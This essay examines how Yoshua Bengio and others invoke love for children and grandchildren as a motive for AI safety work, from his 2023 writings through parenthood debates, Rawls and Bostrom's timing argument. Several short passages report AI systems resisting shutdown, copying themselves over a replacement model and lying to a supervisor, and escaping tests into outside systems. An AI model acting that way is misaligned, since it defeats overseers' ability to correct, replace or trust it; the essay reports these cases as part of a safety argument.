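# Concern for children and grandchildren as a stated motivation for AI safety work

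## Yoshua Bengio's account of why he changed course

Yoshua Bengio is the best-known of the AI researchers who say they turned to the dangers of AI because they feared for their children or grandchildren. He is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for helping to develop deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data and underlies today's AI systems. Since 2023 he has worked mostly on AI safety, the research and policy work intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. He attributes the change to his love for his children and for a grandson who was about a year old when ChatGPT appeared.

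Bengio's main worry is the risk of catastrophe on the scale of mass death, the collapse of democratic government or human extinction. This could come from misuse, for example by someone who wants help building a pathogen, or from loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he explained to a US Senate subcommittee how loss of control could happen. Designers give a system a goal, but they cannot specify every expectation, just as no contract covers every circumstance. A capable system may then satisfy the goal as written but defeat its purpose. It may also resist being switched off, because that would prevent it from reaching the goal.

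### The 2023 version

Bengio first gave a full account of his change of mind, which took months, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay dated 12 August 2023 on his own website. He had treated AI as pure science for most of a career that began in 1986. He then read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of losing control of machines more capable than people. Bengio wrote that he followed the argument intellectually but went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way", because he believed that human-level AI was decades or centuries off and that society would see plenty of benefits first.

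When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he began by hunting for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than the failures did. GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing, although its makers had probably changed little beyond adding computing power and data. He had also spent two years on a method of his own that might close the remaining gap. So he cut his timeline, his estimate of how long it will take to build AI that matches or exceeds human ability, to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. (Two months earlier, Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, had attached 95% to the same range, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.)

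Bengio mentions his grandson, then 20 months old, only after all this. He writes that the boy is very present in his thoughts and that he cannot ignore the empathy he feels "for him and for the multitudes" whose lives the technology may ruin. He writes that his concern "gradually grew" over the winter and spring, and does not say that the child changed his mind. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, a profile for which he spoke later that August, also describes a slow adjustment.

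### The version he has told since 2025

At the TED conference on 8 April 2025, Bengio described playing with ChatGPT in January 2023 while his grandson played with old family toys. He realized then that AI was moving faster than he had expected (Bengio, 2025, *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*).

In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Bengio (2025) said that he had known some of the safety arguments but had not taken them seriously until he thought about his children and the grandchild beside him, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. He said the emotion that made him pivot was "love, not fear". In May 2025, Bengio (2025) wrote in *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* that his perspective had "completely changed in January 2023", and that the thought of what might happen to his loved ones left him no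 choice but to give the rest of his career to the problem. In a January 2026 interview for Fortune, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest*, he told Goldman (2026) that the realisation had "exploded in my face".

The dates in Bengio's two accounts are consistent. A child of 20 months in August 2023 was about 13 months old that January, which fits the "just a bit more than a year old" that Bengio gave on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in December 2025. But in the later account, he describes one month of reading and testing instead of several, and a feeling that accompanied his reasoning in the 2023 account becomes the reason he changed course.

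Bengio has become more critical of his own past. In 2023 he wrote that he had believed the arguments for setting the risk aside. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said that he had been "hiding behind" the belief that the danger was far away. On stage he contrasts love with fear, but he told the same interviewer that he had been anxious at first, and worried about his children and grandchild. He words the contrast more carefully in *Introducing LawZero*, on his own site, where he says that what moves him is "not fear for myself but love".

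### Why the arguments alone did not move him

In Bengio's account, the main thing to explain is why he took so long to change course. He had encountered the idea of losing control of AI more than ten years earlier, and one of his students, David Krueger, kept pressing him on it. He attributes the delay to motivated reasoning, which means believing something because one wants it to be true, not because the evidence supports it. He was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work. He told 80,000 Hours that money had nothing to do with it. In speaking to Goldman, he described people who do not even let a thought arise if it threatens their self-image.

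Bengio says that while he believed the timeline was long, he could accept Russell's argument without acting on it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 ended that belief, but he still wanted to think well of his life's work. He cites a Buddhist idea that reason alone is too weak to overcome an emotion that pushes a person the wrong way, so a second emotion is needed to counter it. For him, that second emotion was love of his children. He said he could not have lived with himself if he had simply carried on after ChatGPT.

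Bengio's love for his family cannot by itself explain why he changed course, because he was already a father when he read Russell's book and he kept his research plans. The new element was evidence that shortened his timeline for human-level AI. He hints at how the timeline and his love for his family are connected but doesn't spell it out. On his old estimate, the danger might well fall on people he would never meet, but on the new one, his grandson would be between 6 and 21 when human-level AI arrived.

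The combination also does not work on everybody. According to Bengio's Senate testimony, LeCun had shortened his timeline as well, but Goldman reports that LeCun does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. An interviewer has pointed out to Bengio that AI developers have children too, and Bengio admits he does not know why the emotion works for some people and not others.

### What the grandson explains and what he does not

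The grandson helps to explain why Bengio acted. He is no evidence that the danger is real, and Bengio's case for that makes no use of him. The summary of reasons in the June 2023 FAQ runs through the possibility of superhuman AI within years, the advantages of digital machines over brains, the size of the potential harm, and the ways in which a system could act in the world by persuading or paying people. There Bengio also invited readers to work out the risk for themselves by putting probabilities on four statements, assuming no new regulation:

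- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: if A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

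The chance of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C comes true, if the two are independent. Someone who puts A, B and C at 50% each and trusts the defences to hold 80% of the time gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. Someone who agrees on A, B and C but trusts the defences to hold 99% of the time gets less than 0.4%. This large disagreement depends entirely on facts about technology and institutions, so having a grandchild should not change any of the four numbers.

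Bengio has since cited experiments to support his case. In the FAR.AI talk, he described a test in which an AI system read in its files that a newer version would replace it, copied itself over the newer version, and then told its supervisor that it did not know what had happened. He noted that this took place in a controlled setting. Such results bear on whether his view is correct, but they came too late to explain why he changed his mind in 2023.

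### Whether love biases him as pride once did

Love for a small child could be biasing Bengio's judgment towards alarm, just as pride in his work may once have biased it towards comfort. He raised a similar concern in his August 2023 essay, where he wrote that cognitive biases were most likely still at work in his own thinking. He urged people with strong positions on both sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

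Rob Wiblin, who hosted the 80,000 Hours interview, said more bluntly that each side explains away the other's beliefs. Worried researchers say that their opponents want to feel good about their jobs, and the opponents reply that the worried researchers have read too much science fiction. Wiblin finds the second charge unpersuasive when people make it against him, so he doubts that the first persuades anyone else. Bengio agreed, and said that one has to consider the counterarguments one at a time, as he had tried to do. For a while he hoped that somebody would reassure him, and he sought out people who thought things would be fine, but they did not convince him.

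Bengio is describing his own open-mindedness, so his account is limited evidence. His June 2023 FAQ provides some support from the time, since he opens it by saying that he would really like to be convinced that there is no need to worry. Love for a grandchild also does not obviously bias a person towards alarm. Motivated reasoning means believing what one wants to believe, and no grandfather wants to believe that his grandson may not grow up, so love should have made Bengio easier to reassure. It seems likelier that love lowers the level of risk a person will accept, just as a parent calls the doctor about a cough sooner than a stranger would, without thinking that the child is dying.

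Bengio may have since developed a more serious bias that has little to do with love for his family. He has built a second career on the view that the danger is real. He blames his failure to see the danger before 2023 on the wish to feel good about his work, and the same wish now gives him a reason to keep holding that view.

Bengio's main defence is that his conclusion does not need an exact probability. Wiblin's summary of the interview quotes him as saying that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him, and he ties this to the world he wants for his children. He declined to update the 20% chance of doom that Wiblin recalled from 2023 because, he said, no data exist from which to calculate such a number. He argues for precaution when the harm could be extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. The 2023 essay uses an example from the early days of nuclear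 physics. Enrico Fermi thought the conservative response to a 10% possibility of a nuclear chain reaction was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and prepare.

This is a good argument for doing something, and safety research costs little compared with what is at stake. It is a weaker guide to how much to do. Calling a risk unacceptable does not settle how much to give up to remove the last 1%, and some precautions carry risks of their own. Wiblin said that he would accept somewhat more risk than Bengio because AI could help reduce other dangers. Bengio replied that the standard he was asking for, about 99.999%, covered only deceptive behaviour by AI systems. His love for his family is relevant because it helps him grasp how bad the outcome would be for people he cares about, though a 1% chance that everyone dies should be enough to alarm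 someone without grandchildren.

### How much a later retelling can establish

Bengio's writings from around the time he changed course do not mention his family. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, written soon after 29 March 2023, he explained why he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He discussed machines that can pass for people in conversation, disinformation, the concentration of power and the commercial rivalry that ChatGPT had set off. He said that an unexpected acceleration had changed his opinion. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great weight to the far future, and asked readers not to neglect harm to people alive today. In his Senate testimony, the passage about the turning point covers only what the new systems could do.

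Little can be concluded from this silence, since a scientist asking governments for regulation has good reason to leave out his grandson. The boy does appear by August 2023, seven months after the scene with the toys, so Bengio did not add him to the story for the stage in 2025. The early texts are, however, evidence against a single decisive moment. In the essay, Bengio names GPT-4 among the things that changed his mind, and it had not been released to the public in January 2023. His worry may well have started that month, but his change of mind cannot have been complete by then.

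There is also reason not to rely heavily on exact recollection. In May 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted Bengio as telling the BBC, "You could say I feel lost." Ten weeks later, he wrote that he had never said he felt "lost" over his life's work, as the BBC's headline claimed, and gave a different quotation as his actual words. If accounts of one sentence can differ that soon, a claim about which feeling was decisive, made more than two years later, is even less reliable. Nobody can test whether he would have changed course that winter without his grandson. Hinton also became far more worried after ChatGPT, which suggests that the technology alone could greatly change the views of a researcher of that generation.

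It is credible that love for his family made Bengio unable to set the danger aside and has kept him working on it since. Even he can only guess whether he would have carried on as before without it.

### What he did next

Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* reports that on 29 March 2023 he signed a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory did. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, this time alongside the heads of leading AI companies. He testified before the Senate subcommittee on 25 July. That November he became chair of what is now the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science for policymakers that 30 countries set up, modelled on the UN's climate panel. He has also made his case directly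 to governments, and told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that he had talked to at least a dozen of them in the past year.

On 3 June 2025, LawZero (2025) announced its launch as a nonprofit, led by Bengio, that would design AI to be safe from the start. Its main project, which he calls Scientist AI, is a system that learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true and has no goals of its own. It would first be used to check other AI systems, blocking actions it predicts will cause harm.

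Bengio told Goldman in January 2026 that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem, but that his optimism had since risen "by a big margin". In April he attributed this mostly to eight months of mathematical work on the conditions under which such a system would stay honest. Wiblin reports that Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the method would be as solid in practice or arrive in time to matter.

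Bengio's new optimism counts in his favour because it suggests that his view of the danger does not rest on affection alone. He presumably loves his grandson as much as he did in 2023, yet he lowered his estimate of one danger when he thought he had found a way round it. But his optimism comes from his own research, and he has said himself that people readily think well of their own work.

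## Appeals to family in public advocacy and in calls to change jobs

Bengio also talks about his grandson to persuade other people. A forecast about AI usually consists of a probability and a range of years, and few people feel much about either. If the speaker mentions a particular child, listeners can picture how old she will be when the forecast falls due. They also see the speaker differently, because most of them cannot judge an expert's claims about neural networks but know what it is to worry about a son or daughter. Since every country has parents, the appeal can also persuade people abroad who would not be moved by an argument about national advantage. It does not make the danger any more likely, and speakers have used it to support requests as different as licensing AI companies and bombing data centres.

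### Bengio at the UN Security Council

Bengio addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. That summer, PBS reported, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, about a week apart, that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into outside computer systems without permission. Most of *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* deals with such incidents and what governments should do about them. Bengio asked governments to license the most capable AI systems as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe both to train and to release, report every security incident, and carry liability insurance.

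He mentions his family only near the end, when he compares the world's situation to a car speeding into dense fog with his children and grandson beside him. The comparison suits his case for precaution, because a driver in fog slows down without knowing the odds that a lorry is stopped ahead, and does so sooner with a child in the car. But it also makes slowing down seem to have almost no downside, since a driver who brakes loses only a few minutes. Much of the disagreement is about whether we would lose so little by slowing AI.

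In the passage, Bengio makes the danger personal but doesn't say when he expects it. He had spoken of 10 or 20 years in a talk the year before, but he told the Council only that the dangers were "real and imminent".

He also said that he was no different from any other parent or grandparent, though he helped to invent the technology and relied on expertise for the factual part of the speech. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. He gave the right kind of answer, saying that the AI agents' behaviour is well documented and that many independent experts have validated it. Speaking as a grandfather instead shows the diplomats that he has the same thing to lose as they do.

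He then describes a mother in Shanghai who wants AI to improve her sons' lives and a father in Chicago who wants his daughters to thrive because of it. The cities are in the two countries that lead in AI. Neither parent is against AI, and a Chinese or American diplomat could agree with the whole description without conceding anything about their government's aims.

But two parents who want the same thing may still disagree about how to get it. The father in Chicago may think his daughters will be safest if the United States builds the most powerful systems first, and the mother in Shanghai may think the same about China. Both might prefer that every country slow down but fear that only their own would.

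Two weeks later Bengio himself recalled such a case. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the UN with a US plan to put the atomic bomb under international control. The plan failed within a year because, according to Bengio, neither side would leave the race first. Americans and Russians presumably loved their children then too, but that didn't save the plan. Bengio's proposals elsewhere in the speech, such as a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, are more relevant to that problem than his example of the two parents.

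### The letter to researchers at AI companies

The 1946 comparison comes from *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to people who work at the companies that build the most capable AI models. Bengio addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. The news site Transformer published it on 8 October.

He begins the letter by briefly describing his own change of course, saying he found it unbearable to leave the future of his "children and grandchildren" to chance. At first he asks readers only to examine themselves in the same way and think honestly about whether to keep contributing to work that could bring humanity close to disaster. Later he tells those who truly prioritise safety that it is time to leave.

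It takes several more premises to get from grandchildren to a resignation, and Bengio's family supports none of them:

- Safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the aim of getting the next model out.
- The usual excuses for racing fail. Companies say that China must not get there first, or that they alone would use the technology morally, but Bengio thinks that no country or company is ready to build such AI safely.
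- Governments are not on track to regulate in time.
- Researchers have somewhere better to go. He points to LawZero, his own nonprofit, and says that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

Someone could love her children as much as Bengio loves his and reject any of these.

He concedes that those who stay have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to bring about change. A safety researcher might share all of Bengio's fears and still decide that staying is the best way to protect her young son, because her replacement would probably care less. Her leaving would make things worse if the company simply hired someone less careful, but it might make things better if enough people left with her to slow the company down or make a government pay attention.

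Many of the people Bengio is writing to already believe the danger is real. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports what two Anthropic employees wrote that September, after their colleague Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that employees of AI companies are more concerned the more senior they are.

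Bengio's story about his family describes how he stopped ignoring the risks of AI. People like Hubinger and Marks already recognize those risks, and they were still in their jobs when they wrote this. Bengio seems to know that such people exist, since he quotes Coxon's account in TIME of colleagues who have accepted that the race is happening and quietly try to make their own part of it safe. The obstacle for these people is fatalism, which is presumably why Bengio keeps repeating that there is a choice. Employees can also act on their worry without resigning. Nolan reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development.

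Readers have reason to be a little wary of the letter. Bengio is recruiting, and says that LawZero and similar groups lack time and "people like you". He also writes that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable, but LawZero is building AI too and cannot promise zero risk. The useful comparison is how much risk a researcher would add or remove in each job, and an appeal to grandchildren does not help to estimate that.

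### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger of superhuman AI since the early 2000s, made a far more drastic appeal to family in TIME in March 2023. He was responding to the open letter, signed by Bengio, that asked for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short, since making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a ceiling on computing power that would fall over time. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

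Yudkowsky conveyed the seriousness of the situation by describing the grief of seeing a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she would not get the chance to grow up. If this was "the insider conversation", he wrote, it was too late to be playing political chess over six months. Children usually lose their first tooth at about six, so the image implies a timeline of a dozen years at most. This is more precise than anything in Bengio's speech, and easy for a parent to grasp. Yudkowsky also argued that a request as large as his could succeed only if policymakers realised that carrying on as usual would kill their own children too.

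In Bengio's car analogy his family is in danger, whereas Yudkowsky says that everyone will die if AI development goes ahead. His proposal makes sense only if that outcome is close to certain, because it accepts a higher risk of nuclear war, which would also kill children. A parent should accept that risk only if the danger from AI is much greater. One reader who put the chance of catastrophe below 20% called the plan insane, but granted that it made sense for somebody who put it above 99%. The anecdote about the tooth gives no reason to raise an estimate from below 20% to above 99%.

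The passage caused an argument online. A commenter who worked full time on AI risk objected that it came from the partner of one insider, a man "on the absolute extreme end" of opinion in the field, and did not represent the insider conversation. The commenter thought that an ordinary reader could easily be misled about this, and that no existing argument was rigorous enough to support a flat prediction that everyone will die.

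Another participant replied that the passage probably brought the public closer to the truth, because people do not realise how seriously experts take the possibility. This participant guessed that most of the people building the technology, weighted by contribution, put the risk above roughly 5%. They had felt exactly the same way about their daughter for about two years, since concluding that human-level AI might come soon.

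A survey from the year before the essay partly supports both the critic and the reply. According to Nolan, the research group AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. These are alarming numbers for people to attach to their own field, so the reply was right that experts took the danger seriously. But somebody who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster still expects her daughter to grow up. The critic was right about Yudkowsky's wording, which made a rare belief sound normal. The reply shows that some people outside his household shared the belief, and by 2026 researchers were a good deal more willing to speak this way in public, though Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" is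 still far from certainty.

Readers also disagreed about whether the essay would help. A participant in the same exchange, who admired Yudkowsky, expected it to do more harm than good because so many people dislike him. Someone else shared it with four friends who did not work on AI. One thought drastically slowing development made sense, though she found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone. Another agreed that safeguards were needed but found the essay overwrought and its argument incomplete. Experiments on persuasion provide better evidence than the reactions of four friends.

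### Whether to have children at all

People who worry about AI have drawn opposite conclusions about whether to have children. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over its conduct, said in 2026 that he had told his wife they should have no more children. Julia Wise, who has written for years about parenthood and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, argued in 2024 that having children remains reasonable.

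In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Wise considers whether it is fair to create a life that AI may cut short. She thinks it is, because a reasonably happy life that ends early is better for the person than never being born. She suggests that most children are having a pretty good time by about the age of one, so even 5, 10 or 20 years would be well worth having. She also notes that a friend's parents faced a similar question in the 1980s. They asked their priest whether they should have a child when there might be a nuclear war, and the priest said yes.

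Wise assumes in this argument that the worst outcome is death. She acknowledges this and says she has not properly thought through the case in which AI leads to a dystopia or to torture. This is a large gap, because a short good life may be worth starting even if a long terrible one is not. Two people who agree on the odds of catastrophe could therefore disagree about having a baby, because they expect different kinds of catastrophe or disagree about whether a short life is better than none.

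Wise treats the effect on a parent's work as a separate matter. She accepts that some people may put the work first, while others may not let it decide something as personal as having children. She doubts theories that parenthood makes people more productive or motivated, especially mothers, and this counts against the hope that having children will turn researchers towards safety. She also thinks that treating childlessness as a sign of dedication would damage the field.

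### Warnings that leave family out

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger of AI, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he argues that digital intelligence may have an unexpected advantage over biological intelligence and that people could lose control of it. Unlike Bengio, he does not appeal to his family there, though he may well worry about them too.

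Hinton also advises young researchers on what to work on. He asks them to compare the number of people making AI better with the much smaller number trying to stop it getting out of control, and then asks, "Where could you make the most impact?" This advice is broadly similar to that in Bengio's letter, and it applies equally to people without children. The advice doesn't cover whether to do the work inside or outside a company.

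Coxon did not cite family either, in the reasons for resigning that Nolan reports. He had spent three years on research into training AI models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and said that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were caught in a race to get there first. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes him asking other researchers whether they want to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. She reports that his post drew more than 150 million views within days and may have been the first such warning to reach the mainstream, so an appeal to family is not necessary for reaching a large audience. Forlini complained that the post was vague and offered no proof, which mentioning children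 would not have fixed.

Coxon showed his sincerity differently, by leaving Anthropic before his shares vested, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Forlini counts this in Coxon's favour because nobody can accuse him of profiting from the company he criticises. Giving up the shares is better evidence of sincerity than mentioning one's grandchildren, since anybody who has grandchildren can mention them without giving anything up.

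Others who left in 2026 gave different reasons. CNN (2026) reported in February that the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team had warned that "the world is in peril", and that a departing OpenAI researcher worried that the technology could manipulate users. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

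New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that October. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) summarises their reasons for leaving in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司*. These included fear of losing control of the technology, opposition to military work, and the belief that research on unemployment would go better outside the companies. Family comes up only in passing, as something people gained by leaving.

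Unlike Bengio, who says he had not taken the danger seriously before he changed course, many of the people who left had known about it all along, and some had joined the companies because of it. According to 不懂经, they had lost trust in the companies and the people who run them. Love for a child may explain why someone starts to take a danger seriously, but it hardly explains this loss of trust.

Coxon is also 27, and he warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone his age who believes that has plenty of reason to fear for his own life.

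## Whether concern for one's own children is a reason to slow AI down

Someone who has a two-year-old and thinks AI could kill everyone within 20 years seems to have an obvious reason to want AI slowed down. This reason comes from partial concern, or caring more about particular people, such as one's family, than about strangers. Impartial concern gives equal weight to everyone's interests. The two often, but not always, support the same policy. Some people who run AI companies have children and continue to develop AI.

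### What partial concern can justify

Arguments for preventing human extinction often rely on the huge number of people who might live in the future. Many people are unpersuaded because they doubt that they owe anything to someone who may never be born. If the danger is near, a parent doesn't need to settle this question. A child who is two today will be 12 or 22 after the 10 or 20 years that Bengio has spoken of, and hardly anyone denies that her parents should protect her.

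Concern for one's own children can also be a reason to protect everyone. Parents can protect a child from many dangers without helping anyone else, for instance by moving away from a polluted river, but they cannot protect a child from human extinction without preventing it for everyone. A father who cared only about his family would therefore still have reason to support a treaty that protected the whole world.

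Concern for one's own children is a reason to slow AI down only if money cannot protect them from the harm. If AI mostly threatened jobs, rich parents could leave their children shares in AI companies and hope for fast progress. A parent who expects dangerous AI in 100 years also has little reason to slow it down for their own children's sake, though the danger would be just as bad for the people alive then.

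### What impartial concern adds

Love for one's own child is a good reason to vote for slowing AI but a poor reason to spend a career on it. Suppose a researcher's career lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Her daughter's risk of death would fall by the same amount, and the researcher could probably protect her more by checking that her car seat is fitted correctly. But across the 8 billion people now alive, the same work would save 8,000 lives on average. So anyone who changes career over AI is probably moved by concern for more than their own family. Bengio, for example, wrote of his empathy for "the multitudes" as well as his grandson.

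Impartial concern also covers people without children, strangers abroad and, on some versions, generations not yet born. The philosopher John Rawls at first relied on family feeling to justify saving for later generations. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it or which generation they belonged to. He supposed that they all belonged to the same generation, so they could agree to leave nothing to their successors without losing what earlier generations had saved for them. To prevent this, he assumed that they cared about their descendants, at least for the next two generations.

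The assumption looks ad hoc, because Rawls otherwise has these people take no interest in one another. It also makes justice towards the future depend on affection, which is awkward for people without children, and it gives no protection against a harm 200 years away. The philosopher Jane English argued in 1977 that Rawls did not need the assumption. Rawls later dropped it, and in *Political Liberalism* (1993) he asked people to choose a rule of saving that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

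The two-generation limit hardly matters if the danger from AI is 20 years away. Rawls's later rule is harder to apply, because a catastrophe could prevent later generations from existing, and people who never exist cannot have wanted anything from us. Someone who thinks their absence would be a terrible loss must believe that possible people count too. That claim is much more disputed than the claim that strangers count as much as one's own children.

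### Parents who build AI

Having children doesn't stop people from building AI. Several company leaders discuss this in the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Daniel Roher, one of its directors, began work on it when he was about to become a father, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). He began his interviews by asking people whether they would have a child today, given the state of AI, according to *Movie Review* by the blogger thezvi.

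Sam Altman's answer got the strongest reaction at the premiere, Silverstein (2026) reports in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*. Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." But according to thezvi, he also acknowledged in the film that the whole thing is scary. He may have been answering different questions, since he also said he was not worried about children growing up with AI, according to Briefly's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts on whether you should have*, which summarises a Business Insider article.

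Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, called it "a great time to have a kid". Lee reports on the Korean site DigitalToday that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was warmly in favour of having children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was a great deal of uncertainty and that people should do what they were going to do anyway, though he admitted that this was not a satisfying answer.

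Yudkowsky gave the bleakest answer. Fortune (2026) reports that he advises people against having children, whereas thezvi says that he ruled out having children himself and that the worried interviewees did not try to dissuade others. *The AI Doc* (2026), by disassociated, quotes a remark from the trailer about people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school.

These answers are weak evidence of how dangerous the company leaders think AI is. Someone can think the risk is high and still believe a short life is well worth starting, as Julia Wise does. Similarly, thezvi takes the threat of extinction seriously but agrees with the optimists about having children. A chief executive also can't easily tell a film crew that his own product makes him afraid to start a family.

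A later interview with Altman is more informative because it allows a rough comparison of his views before and after he became a father in early 2025. Smith (2025), in *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he’s a dad now*, reports that he told Bloomberg that June that fatherhood had "totally rewired" his priorities. When the interviewer pressed him on whether it had changed his view of building advanced AI, he replied that he had really wanted to get it right before and still did. He said people had told him that having a child would lead him to make better decisions for humanity, but he did not name a decision that fatherhood had changed.

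Bengio could not say why other AI developers don't stop out of love for their children. They may think the risk is small, expect AI to cure diseases their children would otherwise suffer from, or believe that someone less careful will build it if they stop. Tristan Harris, who campaigns for AI safety and appears in the film, told Democracy Now! that the race will change only when people are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to a rival.

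A loving parent could hold any of these beliefs, though some of them may come from motivated reasoning. Calling the builders bad parents doesn't show that they are wrong. The disagreement described so far is about facts, and one might expect people who settled the facts to agree on a policy.

### Bostrom's case for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument weakens the case for slowing AI down out of concern for one's own children. Bostrom helped to make extinction from AI a serious subject, and much of his earlier work rested on the value of the far future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead takes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, here those alive now. He asks when those people should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares it to risky surgery for a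 condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive now will otherwise die, and AI-driven medicine might prevent most of those deaths, so during any delay, people will die whom it might have saved.

His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left. If the new medicine held everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a chance *x* that AI kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy if

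(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

Very few parents would accept a 90% chance that their family dies next week in exchange for a 10% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom recognises that people value extra years less when they already have many, and that they may care less about the distant future. Accounting for both usually makes the best date to launch AI later, but the delay mostly stays modest unless the starting risk is very high.

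### One family, two answers

The effect of age is easiest to see in a family with a young child and a grandparent. Suppose, for illustration, that a ten-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and that over those ten years the child has a 0.2% chance of dying of something else and the grandparent has a 20% chance.

If superintelligence arrives now, each of them has a 90% chance of reaching the good outcome. If it arrives in ten years, they must first live that long and then survive its arrival:

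- Child: 0.998 × 0.95 = 94.8%
- Grandparent: 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%

The delay helps the child by about 5 percentage points and hurts the grandparent by 14, so their interests conflict even though they agree on every fact. With these numbers, delay benefits people whose chance of dying within the ten years is below 5.3%, which is roughly the risk for somebody in their fifties in a rich country. The child's parents would probably gain from delay. Bengio, who is in his sixties, would probably lose, so if he accepted these numbers, campaigning for delay would be a sacrifice.

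The grandparent cares about more than his own survival. If he values his grandchild's life at least three times as much as his own, the child's 5 points outweigh his 14. The same is true if he has three grandchildren and values each as much as himself. Many grandparents would gladly accept that trade.

Bostrom thinks that concern for kin might come to "roughly a wash", because young people may want AI sooner for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He is right if the old and the young give each other's interests equal weight, since the family's total then still favours speed. But he offers no evidence that they do, and many grandparents who would die for a grandchild would be horrified if the grandchild died for them. If the old care more about the young than the young care about them, concern for kin favours delay.

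### How the paper treats age

Bostrom says that the old and the sick should generally want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy. He rejects the view that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little, which would favour the young and so a longer delay. He does so partly because new medicine from superintelligence would restore the health that makes extra years worth having. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study shows that old people value their lives, but not that they would put their own lives ahead of their grandchildren's.

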